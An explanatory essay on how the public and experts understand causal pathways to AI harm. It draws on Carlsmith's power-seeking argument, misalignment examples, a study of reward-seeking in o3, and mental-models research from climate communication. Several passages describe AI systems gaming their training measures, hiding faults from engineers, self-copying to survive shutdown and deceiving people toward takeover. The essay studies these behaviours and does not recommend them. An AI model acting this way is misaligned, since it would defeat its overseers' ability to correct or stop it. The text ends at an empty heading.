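# How well the public and experts understand the ways advanced AI could cause harm

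## What it means to understand how AI could cause harm

The harms that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause range from already familiar ones, such as a scam phone call in a cloned voice, to hypothetical and much disputed ones, such as AI systems taking control of the future out of human hands. Understanding how a harm would come about means knowing what would have to happen first, what would follow, and at which point somebody could still prevent it. Surveys often ask people how much these harms worry them and how likely they seem, which are separate questions. How well people understand the harms is a question about specialists (people who work on AI risk, safety or governance) as much as the public, because specialists disagree about many of the steps.

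A causal pathway is a chain of events that leads from building or using an AI system to a harm, with each event making the next possible or likely. A threat model is a specialist's written account of such a chain, including its actors, conditions and steps. A mental model is the set of causes and effects that anyone has in mind when reasoning about how something works. Psychologists have methods for drawing out people's mental models and comparing them with specialist knowledge.

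Knowledge of a pathway to harm is easy to confuse with concern about it, a moral judgement of it, or an estimate of its probability. Suppose a man tells a pollster that he is very worried about AI escaping human control, that it would be wrong for a company to expose everyone else to such a danger, and that he puts the chance at 10%. He could give all three answers sincerely without knowing how a computer program could escape anyone's control, and he may have picked up the 10% from a headline. Conversely, a researcher who can describe every step of the pathway may think it improbable and not worry about it.

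### Three families of pathway

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an evidence review with contributions from more than 100 experts, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. These categories overlap and do not cover every risk.

Malicious use, or misuse, is harm that people cause deliberately with the help of AI. In voice-clone fraud, for example, a criminal with no technical skill can use cheap software to imitate the voice of somebody's daughter. The criminal phones her parents and urgently asks for money, and they send it because they cannot hear the difference. The fraud depends on the parents mistaking the clone for their daughter, and this step seems well supported: in one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, listeners took cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. It is much less clear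 how often such frauds succeed, partly because embarrassed victims do not report them.

An AI system malfunctions when it fails or behaves in a way nobody expected. Most malfunctions are mundane, such as wrong advice or faulty computer code. The extreme case is loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. This requires three conditions: the system has the abilities to undermine human control, it tends to use them that way, and people have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. For example, suppose a company builds a system that can carry out long plans and tell a test from real use, and training has left it with a goal nobody intended. The system behaves well in tests, so the company gives it access to cloud computing and permission to run code. It copies itself to other machines, and the copies keep running after staff notice and switch off the original.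 Without access to cloud computing, this chain of events would stop at the copying step, whatever the system's goal.

Systemic risk arises from how AI changes an economy, an institution or competition, rather than from a single malfunction or culprit. For example, firms may find that AI can do the routine writing they used to give to trainees, so each employee produces more. If customers want enough extra output, the firms may hire more people than before. Otherwise, they need fewer trainees and young people find fewer first jobs, even though every AI system works as its makers intended. The evidence so far fits a narrow version of this scenario. Studies in Denmark and the United States found no relationship between AI and overall employment, while several others found falling employment among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI.

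### From an imperfect measure to an unintended goal

The unintended goal is the link in these chains that most needs explaining, because nobody at the company wanted the system to have it. When an AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend, this is called misalignment. Saying that a system "pursues a goal" describes its behaviour and does not assume that it is conscious.

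Programmers train a modern AI system rather than writing its behaviour line by line. The system produces an output, some measure gives the output a score, and an algorithm adjusts the system's internal connections so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Nobody can write down everything they want from a capable assistant, so the measure is always a stand-in for the real aim. It might be a count of clicks, a test that the code must pass, or a rating from a human reviewer. The measure and the aim agree on most training examples, but some outputs score well without achieving the aim. Whenever the system produces one, training makes it more likely too. A more capable system can find more of these outputs, including some that a reviewer would not recognise as failures.

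There are many small demonstrations of this. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, describes a program that researchers trained to complete a boat race by rewarding it for hitting green blocks along the course. It learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Another program, which people trained by rating its attempts to grasp an object, learned to move its hand so that it appeared to the raters to be grasping. Bengio and colleagues similarly report that human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at giving correct answers.

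An AI can learn the wrong goal even when the measure is perfect, because two goals can earn the same score throughout training. In another experiment in their review, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, so going to the coin and going to that place earned the same score. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Specialists call this goal misgeneralisation, as opposed to goal misspecification, where the measure itself is wrong.

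Carlsmith concedes that such failures are generally easy to fix in weak systems. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) provides evidence from a far more capable system, OpenAI's o3. Researchers trained copies of a model on invented documents describing what its grader (whatever scores its work in training) prefers and what another authority, such as its developers, prefers. They then gave the copies the same task and measured how far their behaviour followed the grader's supposed preferences. When they applied this method to successive stages of o3's training, versions from later stages followed the grader's preferences more on several tasks. Late versions broke promises to be honest when trained on documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task over honesty. The o3 run included no safety training, so the results may overstate the tendency in a finished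 product, but they suggest that the mechanism in the boat race also operates in large language models.

Carlsmith stresses that an AI system may know very well what its developers want, since that knowledge helps it score highly, and still pursue something else. People can easily mistake this for a failure to understand instructions.

### What instrumental convergence adds

Misalignment alone does not threaten the world. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, sends power only to town A, although its designers meant it to supply town B as well. That could do serious damage, but engineers would find the fault and repair it.

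Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. Whatever its goal, an agent will usually achieve more of it if nobody switches the agent off or changes the goal, and if it has more money, computing power and influence. A grid controller that could make plans about the wider world might therefore seek extra computers to improve its service to town A. It might also hide the fault from the engineers, because a repair would end that service. The controller would then be working against the correction of a failure that people could once have fixed, which is how an odd goal in a machine can lead to loss of control.

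The argument that AI may seek power rests on how useful power is, not on human nature. Carlsmith carefully distinguishes it from a common short version, in which AI will want power because people do. As a small illustration, he cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained teams of programs to play hide and seek in a simulated room. The hiders earned rewards only for staying out of sight, but they learned to take the movable blocks and ramps and lock them in place, because control of those objects decided who won.

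Researchers disagree about how much follows from the instrumental convergence thesis. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) distinguishes three claims that people often conflate: that power would help with many goals, that many intelligent agents will in fact pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad notes that money would help him with many goals, but he would not rob a bank for it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Carlsmith treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim about the kinds of system people are likely to build, since training could in principle produce a planner that never considers plans involving power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) formalizes the idea using decision theory and finds some truth in it, but concludes that it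 often predicts little unless one knows the agent's final goals. It predicts more about agents with a real chance of near-absolute power. Someone who understands this part of the pathway should be able to explain why power is useful to a machine, and that its usefulness does not settle whether a given machine will seek it.

### A complete pathway: Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith wrote his report in 2021 at Open Philanthropy, which funds research on AI risk among other causes. He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or military strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that accurately understand what gaining power over people would achieve. He lays out his reasoning more openly than most threat models do, arguing in six premises that such systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He gives each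 premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| By 2070 | Probability, given the premises before it | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive to deploy anyway | 40% | 20.8% |
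| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways and cause, between them, more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He called the original figure highly unstable, and using low and high values for the premises gave him results from about 1% to about 40%. These numbers are several years old, and AI has changed a great deal since, so they are useful here for showing the structure of a pathway rather than as a forecast for today.

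The figure is the product of the premises' probabilities, so changing one of them changes the result in proportion. Someone who thinks the alignment problem is twice as likely to be hard puts 80% on the third premise and gets about 10%. Someone who treats the first premise as certain and changes nothing else gets about 8%. Someone who trusts governments and companies to contain almost every failure before it spreads might put 5% on the fifth premise and get roughly 0.6%.

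Multiplying the probabilities also hides disagreement about the individual premises. A reader might treat the first two premises as certain, put only 10% on the third, and then put 60%, 90% and 95% on the rest. The answer is again about 5%. This reader and Carlsmith would give a pollster the same number while disagreeing about nearly everything that leads to it: whether anyone will build the systems, how hard they are to align, and whether people could recover from a large failure. A researcher can therefore learn very little from a probability alone about how someone thinks AI would cause harm.

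The method has weaknesses, several of which Carlsmith points out. People may give the later premises too low a probability because they find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier ones have come true. They are also reluctant to call anything nearly certain, so adding premises tends to lower the product. As a partial check, Carlsmith condensed the argument into three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The product is also a lower bound, even for the kind of disaster he has in mind, because such a disaster could happen without one of the premises being true.

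The sixth premise is about how bad the result would be, while the other five are about what will happen. Observers in 2070 could check those five by looking at whether the systems exist, who deployed them, how much damage they caused and whether people still hold power. The difference is easy to miss because many writers use "existential catastrophe" to mean human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's power over its own future, which makes the sixth premise true by definition. Carlsmith instead defines it as an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could realistically be, which leaves open whether losing power to AI systems would qualify. A reader who is certain that it wouldn't puts the chance of existential catastrophe by this route at zero, but can still accept every causal step and the 5.4% chance that people permanently lose power.

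### Ethical questions and causal questions

Carlsmith's argument addresses both how people would come to lose power to AI systems and whether, and why, that would be bad. These are different kinds of question, and someone who is good at answering one may not be good at answering the other.

Many people have thought about the ethics of AI harm but not its causes. A moral philosopher can explain what is wrong with subjecting people to a power that they never accepted and cannot remove, without being able to say why a computer program would acquire such power. The same holds for smaller harms. Bengio and colleagues note that many ethicists regard manipulation as harmful in itself, because the manipulated person no longer controls their own behaviour. That explains why manipulation by an AI product matters, but not how it comes about. The cause can be as ordinary as developers optimising a companion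 app to keep users engaged, which can foster dependence or reinforce harmful beliefs.

Conversely, an engineer may be able to explain in detail how a measure can diverge from the aim it is meant to track, yet have no settled view on whether the end of human control would be a tragedy. Carlsmith is in a similar position. Most of his report concerns the second to fifth premises, and he admits that he has not thought very much about the sixth, which says that human disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Thorstad lists grounds on which philosophers might deny the sixth premise while accepting the others. Some hold that adding happy people to the world does not make it better. Others think that our descendants might suffer, or that whatever replaced us might be wiser and more numerous. These objections do not address how AI systems would come to take power.

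Still, the factual premises and the value premise are less separate than their numbering makes them look. Calling an outcome a harm is a value judgment, so any "causal pathway to harm" ends in one. Earlier steps can involve value judgments too. Thorstad quotes a definition by the philosophers Richard Ngo and Adam Bales under which goals are misaligned if they are undesirable from a human perspective, and nobody can apply it without deciding what is desirable. Manipulation raises the same difficulty, since researchers disagree about where legitimate persuasion stops. The value premise can also involve facts, because whether a future run by AI systems would be bad may depend on what those systems would do with it and whether they would be conscious.

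Like safety research, AI ethics research includes causal explanations of harm, not only moral judgements. For example, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's web page *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* briefly explains how bias causes harm: design choices and biased training data make a system less accurate for some groups, who then get worse outcomes and fewer benefits. This pathway is better documented than any route to human extinction.

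Both points are right. The distinction is between questions about causes and questions about values, and researchers in any field can ask both. They can ask how a biased system's training data lowered its accuracy for one group, and also which differences in accuracy are unjust. They can ask how a power-seeking system got its goal, and also what people would lose if it won. Part of the objection still holds, because people choose which outcomes to explain according to their values. So when researchers test what people know by asking "How could AI cause harm?", they leave the choice of harm to the respondent and may well get a moral complaint in reply. If they first specify an outcome in neutral words, such as AI systems holding power that people cannot take back, and then ask how it might come about, the reply is more likely to contain causes that someone can check.

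### A minimal description of a pathway

How much does such a reply need to contain before it describes a pathway at all? A reasonable minimum comes from the AI Risk Repository, a database that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere built out of other people's lists of AI risks. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, took 1,612 risks from 65 such lists and coded each with what they call a causal taxonomy. It has three parts:

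- **Entity:** whether a decision or action by humans or by an AI system causes the risk.
- **Intent:** whether the risk is an expected or an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal.
- **Timing:** whether it occurs before or after the system's deployment.

Each part also has an "other" category, mainly for descriptions that are unclear on that point. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, lists the scheme among its own taxonomies. By March 2026 the Repository had grown to 1,725 risks from 74 sources, according to *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026).

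The voice-clone fraud is easy to classify as human, intentional and after deployment. The shortage of trainee jobs is human, unintentional and after deployment, if the firms' hiring decisions count as the cause. Loss of control is harder to classify. The entity is an AI system, but the intent depends on whether one means the system's goal or its developers' goal, since the system may have been pursuing an outcome that its developers never expected.

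Labels for cause, intent and timing don't describe the steps that lead to harm. A phone scam and an attack with a biological weapon that AI helped to develop get the same codes, though almost everything a person would need to know to prevent them is different. Many written accounts of AI risk don't provide even the information needed for these labels. Slattery and colleagues coded what each source stated and did not fill gaps by interpretation. The cause was an AI system for 41% of the risks, humans for 39%, and something else or ambiguous for 20%. The sources presented 34% of the risks as intentional and 35% as unintentional, and gave no clear indication of intent for 31%. A quarter had no clear timing. Some of these gaps must reflect the format, since an entry in a list may be only a phrase long. But people who study AI risk wrote these lists, so a member of the public who names a danger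 without saying who would cause it, or whether on purpose, is omitting details that specialists often omit too.

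## How researchers test whether people understand a risk

Researchers learn little about whether people understand how a hazard causes harm from ratings of worry and probability, so they have to ask people to describe the process in their own words and compare those descriptions with what specialists know. Psychologists and engineers developed a method for this about 30 years ago, for hazards such as climate change and radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground.

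### The mental models approach

The mental models approach grew out of work by Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman at Carnegie Mellon University. They were reacting to how organisations usually write warnings. According to *Our Mental Models Approach* (Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 2001), the writers ask technical experts what the public should hear, then pass the draft around the office for approval without checking what readers already believe. If readers miss the point, the writers may conclude that the public is stupid or hysterical.

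The approach begins with a diagram of what experts know. Each factor that affects the outcome gets a box, and an arrow joins two boxes when knowing one factor should change a prediction about the other. In a diagram for radon, arrows might run from cracks in a basement floor to the amount of gas indoors, and from there to the risk of lung cancer. Morgan and colleagues point out in *Creating an Expert Model of the Risk* (2001) that no single expert needs to have the whole diagram in mind, and that drawing it can force experts to think harder about how their subject fits together. The diagram should include only what bears on the decision people face, because much expert knowledge would not help with it. *Informing public perceptions about climate change* (Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin, 2017) recommends consulting experts with opposing views on contested topics.

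Researchers then hold long interviews with lay people. The interviewer tries to get them talking while imposing as little as possible of anyone else's ideas and terminology, as Morgan and colleagues put it in *Mental Models Interviews* (2001). The climate interviews opened with "Tell me all about the issue of climate change", and the interviewers then asked follow-up questions about the answers. Interviewers are supposed to keep a neutral tone even when an answer seems plainly wrong. Each interview takes 30 to 90 minutes, and must then be transcribed and each statement matched to the diagram. Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin say that 10 to 15 interviews are typically enough, because by then new people have stopped raising new ideas.

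The interviews often reveal beliefs that the experts would not have thought to ask about. Kara Morgan and Baruch Fischhoff (2023), in *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public*, recall that people in the radon study thought the gas was a long-lasting contaminant, like the waste at a toxic dump. Householders can get rid of radon fairly easily, but someone who doesn't know that has little reason to test their house, even if they understand that radon is dangerous.

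A dozen interviews can show that a belief exists but not how common it is. To measure that, researchers write a questionnaire with fixed answers and give it to many more people, as Morgan and colleagues explain in *Confirmatory Questionnaires* (2001). The questions cover the experts' diagram and the beliefs from the interviews, in the interviewees' own words. Finally, the researchers write an explanation that addresses the most common gaps and errors. They ask some readers to think aloud as they read it, and ideally run an experiment that compares people randomly assigned to receive it with people who were not.

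*Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*, a review based on searches in February 2014, found that more than 100 papers had applied the approach but only 12 had designed and tested an explanation. All 12 reported some benefit, usually a gain in knowledge. But only five reported assigning people at random, and the researchers had often written both the explanation and the questions that tested it. In one of the better experiments, young women who watched a video about sexually transmitted disease learned no more than women who got the same kind of information in print. Yet clinical tests later found such diseases twice as often in the women who had not seen the video, so the knowledge test had not measured whatever made the video useful. The approach therefore has a stronger record of finding out what people believe than of teaching them.

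### What people believed about climate change

The best-known use of the method concerns climate change, which people easily confuse with damage to the ozone layer. The two problems have different main causes. Adding carbon dioxide to the atmosphere, mostly by burning coal, oil and gas, warms the planet because the gas lets sunlight through but absorbs some of the heat that the ground gives off. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once used in spray cans and refrigerators, break down the ozone layer, a band of gas high in the atmosphere that blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light.

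Bostrom, Morgan and colleagues (1994) interviewed lay people for *What Do People Know About Global Climate Change?* and found that most regarded global warming as both bad and highly likely. The interviews also revealed misunderstandings that a survey of concern or probability would have missed. Interviewees tended to confuse the greenhouse effect with ozone loss, and often named spray cans and pollution in general as primary causes of warming. Many expected global warming to cause more skin cancer, which is a consequence of ultraviolet light. The remedies they suggested were mostly about controlling pollution, and they seldom mentioned links to carbon dioxide or energy use.

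For the second part of the study, Read, Bostrom and colleagues (1994) turned these beliefs into a questionnaire. They gave it to two groups of well-educated people who happened to be available, so the results cannot represent the public as a whole. Even these people had a poor grasp of two basic facts: that any significant warming would come mainly from carbon dioxide, and that burning fossil fuels was the largest source of that gas. They also had trouble distinguishing actions that would slow climate change from good environmental practice in general.

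In 2009, 17 years after the original survey in Pittsburgh, researchers gave the same questionnaire to similarly educated people. *Now what do people know about global climate change?* (Reynolds, Bostrom and colleagues, 2010) reports that respondents rarely mentioned ozone as a cause anymore and were far more likely to mention energy use unprompted. They had also begun to distinguish remedies for climate change from other green habits. Many still did not fully understand the role of carbon dioxide and fossil fuels, even after a decade of intense media coverage.

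Interviews with 56 people in the Pacific Northwest of the United States in 2008 gave less encouraging results (Bostrom, Reynolds and Hudson, 2011). A bare majority (51%) cited fossil fuels as a cause of climate change and nearly a third cited carbon dioxide, but almost as many cited ozone depletion. The 2009 survey may have had better results because it deliberately sought out educated people. The most common answer in the interviews, given by 60%, was "pollution". When the interviewers asked what kind, the answers ranged from burning coal to dropping litter. Without that follow-up, a coder would have had to score both answers the same.

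### How a mistaken cause leads to a mistaken remedy

Someone who believes that the planet is warming because the sun shines in through a hole in the ozone layer will want to close the hole, and banning spray cans looks like an obvious way to do it. Few of the people in the 1994 interviews seemed to know that the United States had already banned CFCs for nonessential uses. Getting rid of CFCs does help a little, because they trap some heat, but even a complete repair of the ozone layer would leave the carbon dioxide from cars and power stations in the air.

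This confusion was also common in a larger sample. In the summer of 2010, Yale researchers surveyed 2,030 American adults (NewEnergyNews, 2010). Two-thirds blamed aerosol sprays for global warming, and Grist (2010) reports that about 43% thought it would help to stop rockets from punching holes in the ozone layer. The researchers also grouped Americans by their attitude to global warming. Among the most alarmed, 63% thought the ozone hole contributed significantly to warming, compared with 7% of the most dismissive. People who deny that anything is causing the planet to warm will correctly reject every false cause, so the lower figure doesn't show that the dismissive group understood the atmosphere better. A test therefore has to ask about the true causes too.

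Misunderstanding the cause of a risk can also make delay look safe. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for hundreds of years, while ordinary air pollution usually clears within days. *Public Perceptions of How Long Air Pollution and Carbon Dioxide Remain* (Dryden, Morgan and Bostrom, 2018) reports two surveys, of 119 and 1,013 people, and both groups thought the two last about equally long. Roughly a quarter thought that if climate change proved serious, people could stop it when it happened, which would be reasonable if carbon dioxide cleared as quickly as smog.

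It is less clear how much such errors harm policy. Fleming, Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *Indiscriminate, irrelevant, and sometimes wrong*, interviewed 77 Americans and surveyed two larger samples, of 1,013 and 1,820. People who blamed climate change on problems such as ozone loss and toxic waste were on average 25% more likely to support cutting carbon emissions, even after the researchers controlled for politics and general knowledge. So the confusion seems to have led people to support useless remedies alongside the useful one, rather than instead of it. People who blamed natural variation were 7% less likely to support cutting emissions. These are correlations, and general worry about the environment could partly explain the first. But they suggest that a wrong belief matters most when it implies that nobody needs to act, or when people have only enough money and patience for one remedy.

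### The illusion of explanatory depth

People tend to overrate their understanding of how things work, so researchers can't rely on simply asking them how well they understand a risk. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this tendency the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. They asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood everyday devices such as a zip, a flush toilet and a cylinder lock. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked and rated their understanding again, this time lower. Most people know that the lock turns when the right key goes in, but they have to try explaining it before they notice that they don't know what the key does inside.

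The effect is much weaker for facts, stories and procedures. Adults judge how well they know these far more accurately, according to *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004). This matters for AI because a person may know many facts about it, such as which companies make chatbots or which scientists have issued warnings, and mistake that for knowing how it could cause harm. *Folkscience* (Keil, 2003) adds that shallow understanding can still serve people well, because they know roughly how things work and can judge, to some extent, whose expertise to rely on for the rest.

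Philip Fernbach and colleagues applied the same procedure to politics in 2013. Americans rated how well they understood policies such as a flat tax, a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions and sanctions on Iran, then explained step by step how the policies would work. Afterward, they rated their understanding lower, and their opinions became more moderate. Listing reasons for an opinion did not have the same moderating effect. People can list reasons why a policy is good without explaining what it would do.

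Only part of this result has held up. In 2021 Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio published three close, preregistered replications. People again reported less understanding after trying to explain a policy, but their opinions stayed as extreme as before. The part that replicated matters for testing, because it means that people's ratings of how well they understand a mechanism are a poor guide until they have tried to explain it. There is little reason to exempt specialists, since *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that scientists may overestimate their own explanations in the same way.

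### A scale for AI

Nobody seems to have published a study that applies the whole mental models approach to advanced AI, from expert diagram to tested explanation. One may have escaped notice, since researchers who use the method publish in many fields. Brauner and colleagues use the phrase "mental models" in their research on AI, but they collect ratings rather than people's accounts of causes. Other researchers have tested messages about AI risk without first mapping what their readers believed.

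The methods above suggest a way to grade evidence that someone understands a danger. The scale proposed below uses loss of control as its example, and each level gives stronger evidence than the one above it. No one has yet tried the scale on real respondents.

| Level | What the respondent does | What could still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Recognition | Agrees that people could lose control of AI, when the interviewer names this risk | The respondent may be guessing or being polite |
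| 2. Recall | Mentions it when asked only how AI could cause harm | It may be a phrase from a headline |
| 3. Causal chain | Says what would happen first, and why each event would lead to the next | The respondent may not know which steps the outcome depends on |
| 4. Breaking the chain | Picks a step, says what would prevent it, and explains why the harm would then not follow | The measure might fail in practice |

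The interviewer has to ask recall questions first, because naming the risk would give away the answer. Questions about causes come next, then prevention, then recognition. How well respondents think they understand AI does not count towards any level.

Consider two answers, both invented for this purpose. The first respondent is frightened:

> AI will get cleverer than us and decide it doesn't need us any more. It'll take over, like in the films. The companies only care about money, so somebody has to shut it down while they still can.

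This invented answer reaches level 2. The respondent mentions the danger without being prompted, but doesn't explain why a machine would try to get rid of people or how it would gain the power to do so. "Shut it down" might work, but the respondent doesn't connect it to any step leading to the harm. The remark about money is more promising. If the interviewer asked how money would lead to a takeover, the respondent might say that rival firms would release systems before testing them properly, which would be the start of a causal chain.

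The second respondent is fairly relaxed:

> It gets marked on results, so it might learn to chase good marks instead of doing the job properly. It'd look fine in the tests, so they'd give it free access to the computers. It couldn't get its marks if someone switched it off, so it might copy itself somewhere else first. I doubt it'll happen, but I wouldn't let it onto other machines until an outsider had checked it.

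This invented answer reaches level 4. It covers an unintended goal, a reason to resist being switched off, and the access that makes copying possible, and its remedy would remove that access. The explanation is incomplete because the marking happens mainly in training, and the respondent doesn't say why the system would still seek marks afterwards. The remedy would also leave the bad goal in place. Even so, a policymaker could learn from the answer which safeguard the respondent would support and why.

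Scoring people's understanding is harder for AI than for the greenhouse effect because specialists dispute several of the causal links. For example, Carlsmith and Thorstad disagree about how much the usefulness of power makes an AI system likely to seek it. A fair expert diagram would show both positions, and a scorer would accept either, because someone who explains why that link would probably fail shows as much understanding as someone who expects it to hold.

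### Whether such tests treat the public as ignorant

Tests like this can insult the people who take them. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff criticise what social scientists call the deficit model, the idea that scientists and the public disagree because the public lacks knowledge. Researchers who applied this idea to AI would treat a frightened respondent's worry as a lack of knowledge to be fixed with information. But the respondent may be worried because they have watched companies hide the dangers of their products. That gives them some reason to expect the same from AI companies, whether or not they know how neural networks are trained.

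A low score does not show whether a person's worry is justified. The test measures knowledge of causes, and people can have good reasons for concern without it, such as warnings from experts they have reason to trust. Distrust can also be a form of causal knowledge. "The company would hide a failed test to get its product out first" describes a step on the way to harm, and a good diagram should include it.

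The interviews in the mental models approach can correct the experts as well as the public. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff describe a study in Kenya, where farmers were refusing a chemical dip that would have made poultry carcasses safer to eat. Their reason was that consumers were afraid of the chemicals and did not want to buy the treated meat. The experts had not known this, so their model was incomplete.

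However, distrust is of limited help in deciding what to do. A passenger who distrusts one airline can fly with another, but a voter who distrusts AI companies still has to choose between policies such as outside audits, limits on what AI systems may access and a ban on building them. Which of these would work depends on how the harm would come about.

The objection still partly applies to the choice of who draws the diagram. The approach assumes that the expert model is more accurate than the public's, which is safer to assume about carbon dioxide than about AI. If all the experts came from AI companies, the diagram might cover training methods in great detail and leave out commercial pressure. A respondent who talked only about commercial pressure would then get a low score, despite knowing about a factor the experts had left out.

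## Written analyses of the pathways and the links they leave open

Specialists have written a great deal about AI catastrophes, but few have set out every step that would lead to one. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, writes that most accounts are vague and that hardly any trace how today's AI systems could become a threat to humanity.

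Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) found something similar when they reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. They looked for the material, economic and political conditions that each scenario would need, such as chips, server farms and investment, and almost none of the papers discussed them. Most treated AI as a free-standing agent whose abilities keep growing. Dates and probabilities were very common, however, so many researchers had estimated when an outcome would happen or how likely it was without describing what it would depend on. These conditions matter to a causal account because each one is also a place where somebody could intervene. If a system needs a large data centre, for instance, whoever supplies the electricity could cut it off.

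The reviewers openly criticize the field, and they searched only two databases, in September 2024. They also note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate. Their result is therefore weak evidence about threat models that specialists publish as reports, as Carlsmith did.

### From hazard to harm

Chin's remedy comes from safety engineering. For each of six kinds of catastrophe, Chin names a hazard (a potential source of harm), an event that turns the hazard into actual trouble, and a consequence. A flowchart then follows one example scenario from start to finish, and Chin discusses where along it people could step in. Chin calls the result a "risk pathway model" because "threat model" suggests an attacker, and some of these catastrophes wouldn't have one. Four of the six look like this:

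| Catastrophe | Hazard | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | A model that can carry out cyberattacks | Someone uses it in an attack | Damage to critical infrastructure, broken supply chains, international conflict |
| Gradual loss of control | AI systems with general abilities | AI displaces human labour | People lose their autonomy |
| Environmental harm | Data centres that use a lot of energy | Growing use of carbon-intensive power | Damage to the environment |
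| Geopolitical conflict | Unstable relations between countries | Any event could trigger it | War |

In the gradual pathway, organisations adopt AI systems widely because they are good at many tasks. People lose jobs that pay enough to live on and eventually can't afford basic necessities. Nobody intends this, and no system has to malfunction. Chin points out that the hazard is hard to prevent at the start because it is a product people want. Most of the protection would have to come later, from managing how AI enters society and making sure people can still meet their needs.

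Chin offers the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 as a precedent. A large sell order set off a wave of selling by trading algorithms, which briefly erased almost $1 trillion from the value of US shares. The fall and rebound took less than half an hour, but the shift to automated trading that made them possible had taken years. The comparison supports the idea that slow adoption can end in sudden failure, but not the rest of the pathway, since nobody lost their autonomy and prices recovered.

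The flowchart also skips a step, because people can lose their jobs without losing political power. Unemployed people can vote for a party that promises to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. The flowchart doesn't explain why they wouldn't do that, or why they would lose their autonomy even if they did. The geopolitical row is even vaguer. If any event could start the war, a policymaker learns that relations between countries need attention, but not which event to prevent. Chin acknowledges that each flowchart shows only one of many scenarios, and that no flowchart includes a probability.

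The least detailed account is of sudden loss of control, in which an AI system quickly becomes far more capable than any human and takes over. According to Chin, people who argue for this scenario usually don't spell out the physical steps, and say instead that catastrophe is the default result once somebody builds such a system. Chin based the flowchart for this scenario on a work of fiction and concedes that some readers may find it unrealistic. The steps are often missing because people who fear this outcome mostly want to prevent anyone from building the system, or to align it first, and neither requires a detailed account of what the system would do afterwards.

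### RAND's test of the extinction scenarios

A team at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, did try to work out those last steps. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They reasoned that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

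The team considered nuclear war, pandemics and climate change as possible causes of human extinction. Extinction is a very demanding standard, because even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the team thought a few thousand could eventually revive the species. It concluded that a war using every nuclear weapon in the world would probably leave survivors. It considered engineered pandemics a plausible extinction threat, although an AI system would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. It ruled out ordinary climate change because people could move towards the poles, but thought a deliberate attempt to heat the planet much further could leave them nowhere habitable.

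Vermeer concludes that extinction by AI would be very hard to bring about but not impossible, so the hypothesis did not fully hold. Although one convincing scenario would have refuted the hypothesis, the study could not have proved it by ruling out the scenarios it examined, because an AI system might use some means that the team hadn't considered.

The most useful result may be a list of four requirements that Vermeer's team decided an AI system would have to meet to cause human extinction. It would need to have extinction as its objective, gain control of the physical systems involved, be able to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and be able to keep going after society had collapsed. People can watch for each requirement or try to keep a system from meeting it. Vermeer adds that somebody could plausibly build a system that meets all four, perhaps by accident.

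The study leaves out the outcome in Carlsmith's fifth premise, in which people survive but permanently lose power, which would take much less killing than extinction. Chin's precedent for a sudden takeover is the Chilean coup of September 1973, in which the armed forces overthrew an elected government and ruled for 17 years. Thousands of people reportedly died, a tiny fraction of the population. A calculation of how many people would survive therefore can't show whether AI could end human control.

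### Why a formal model may leave out what matters

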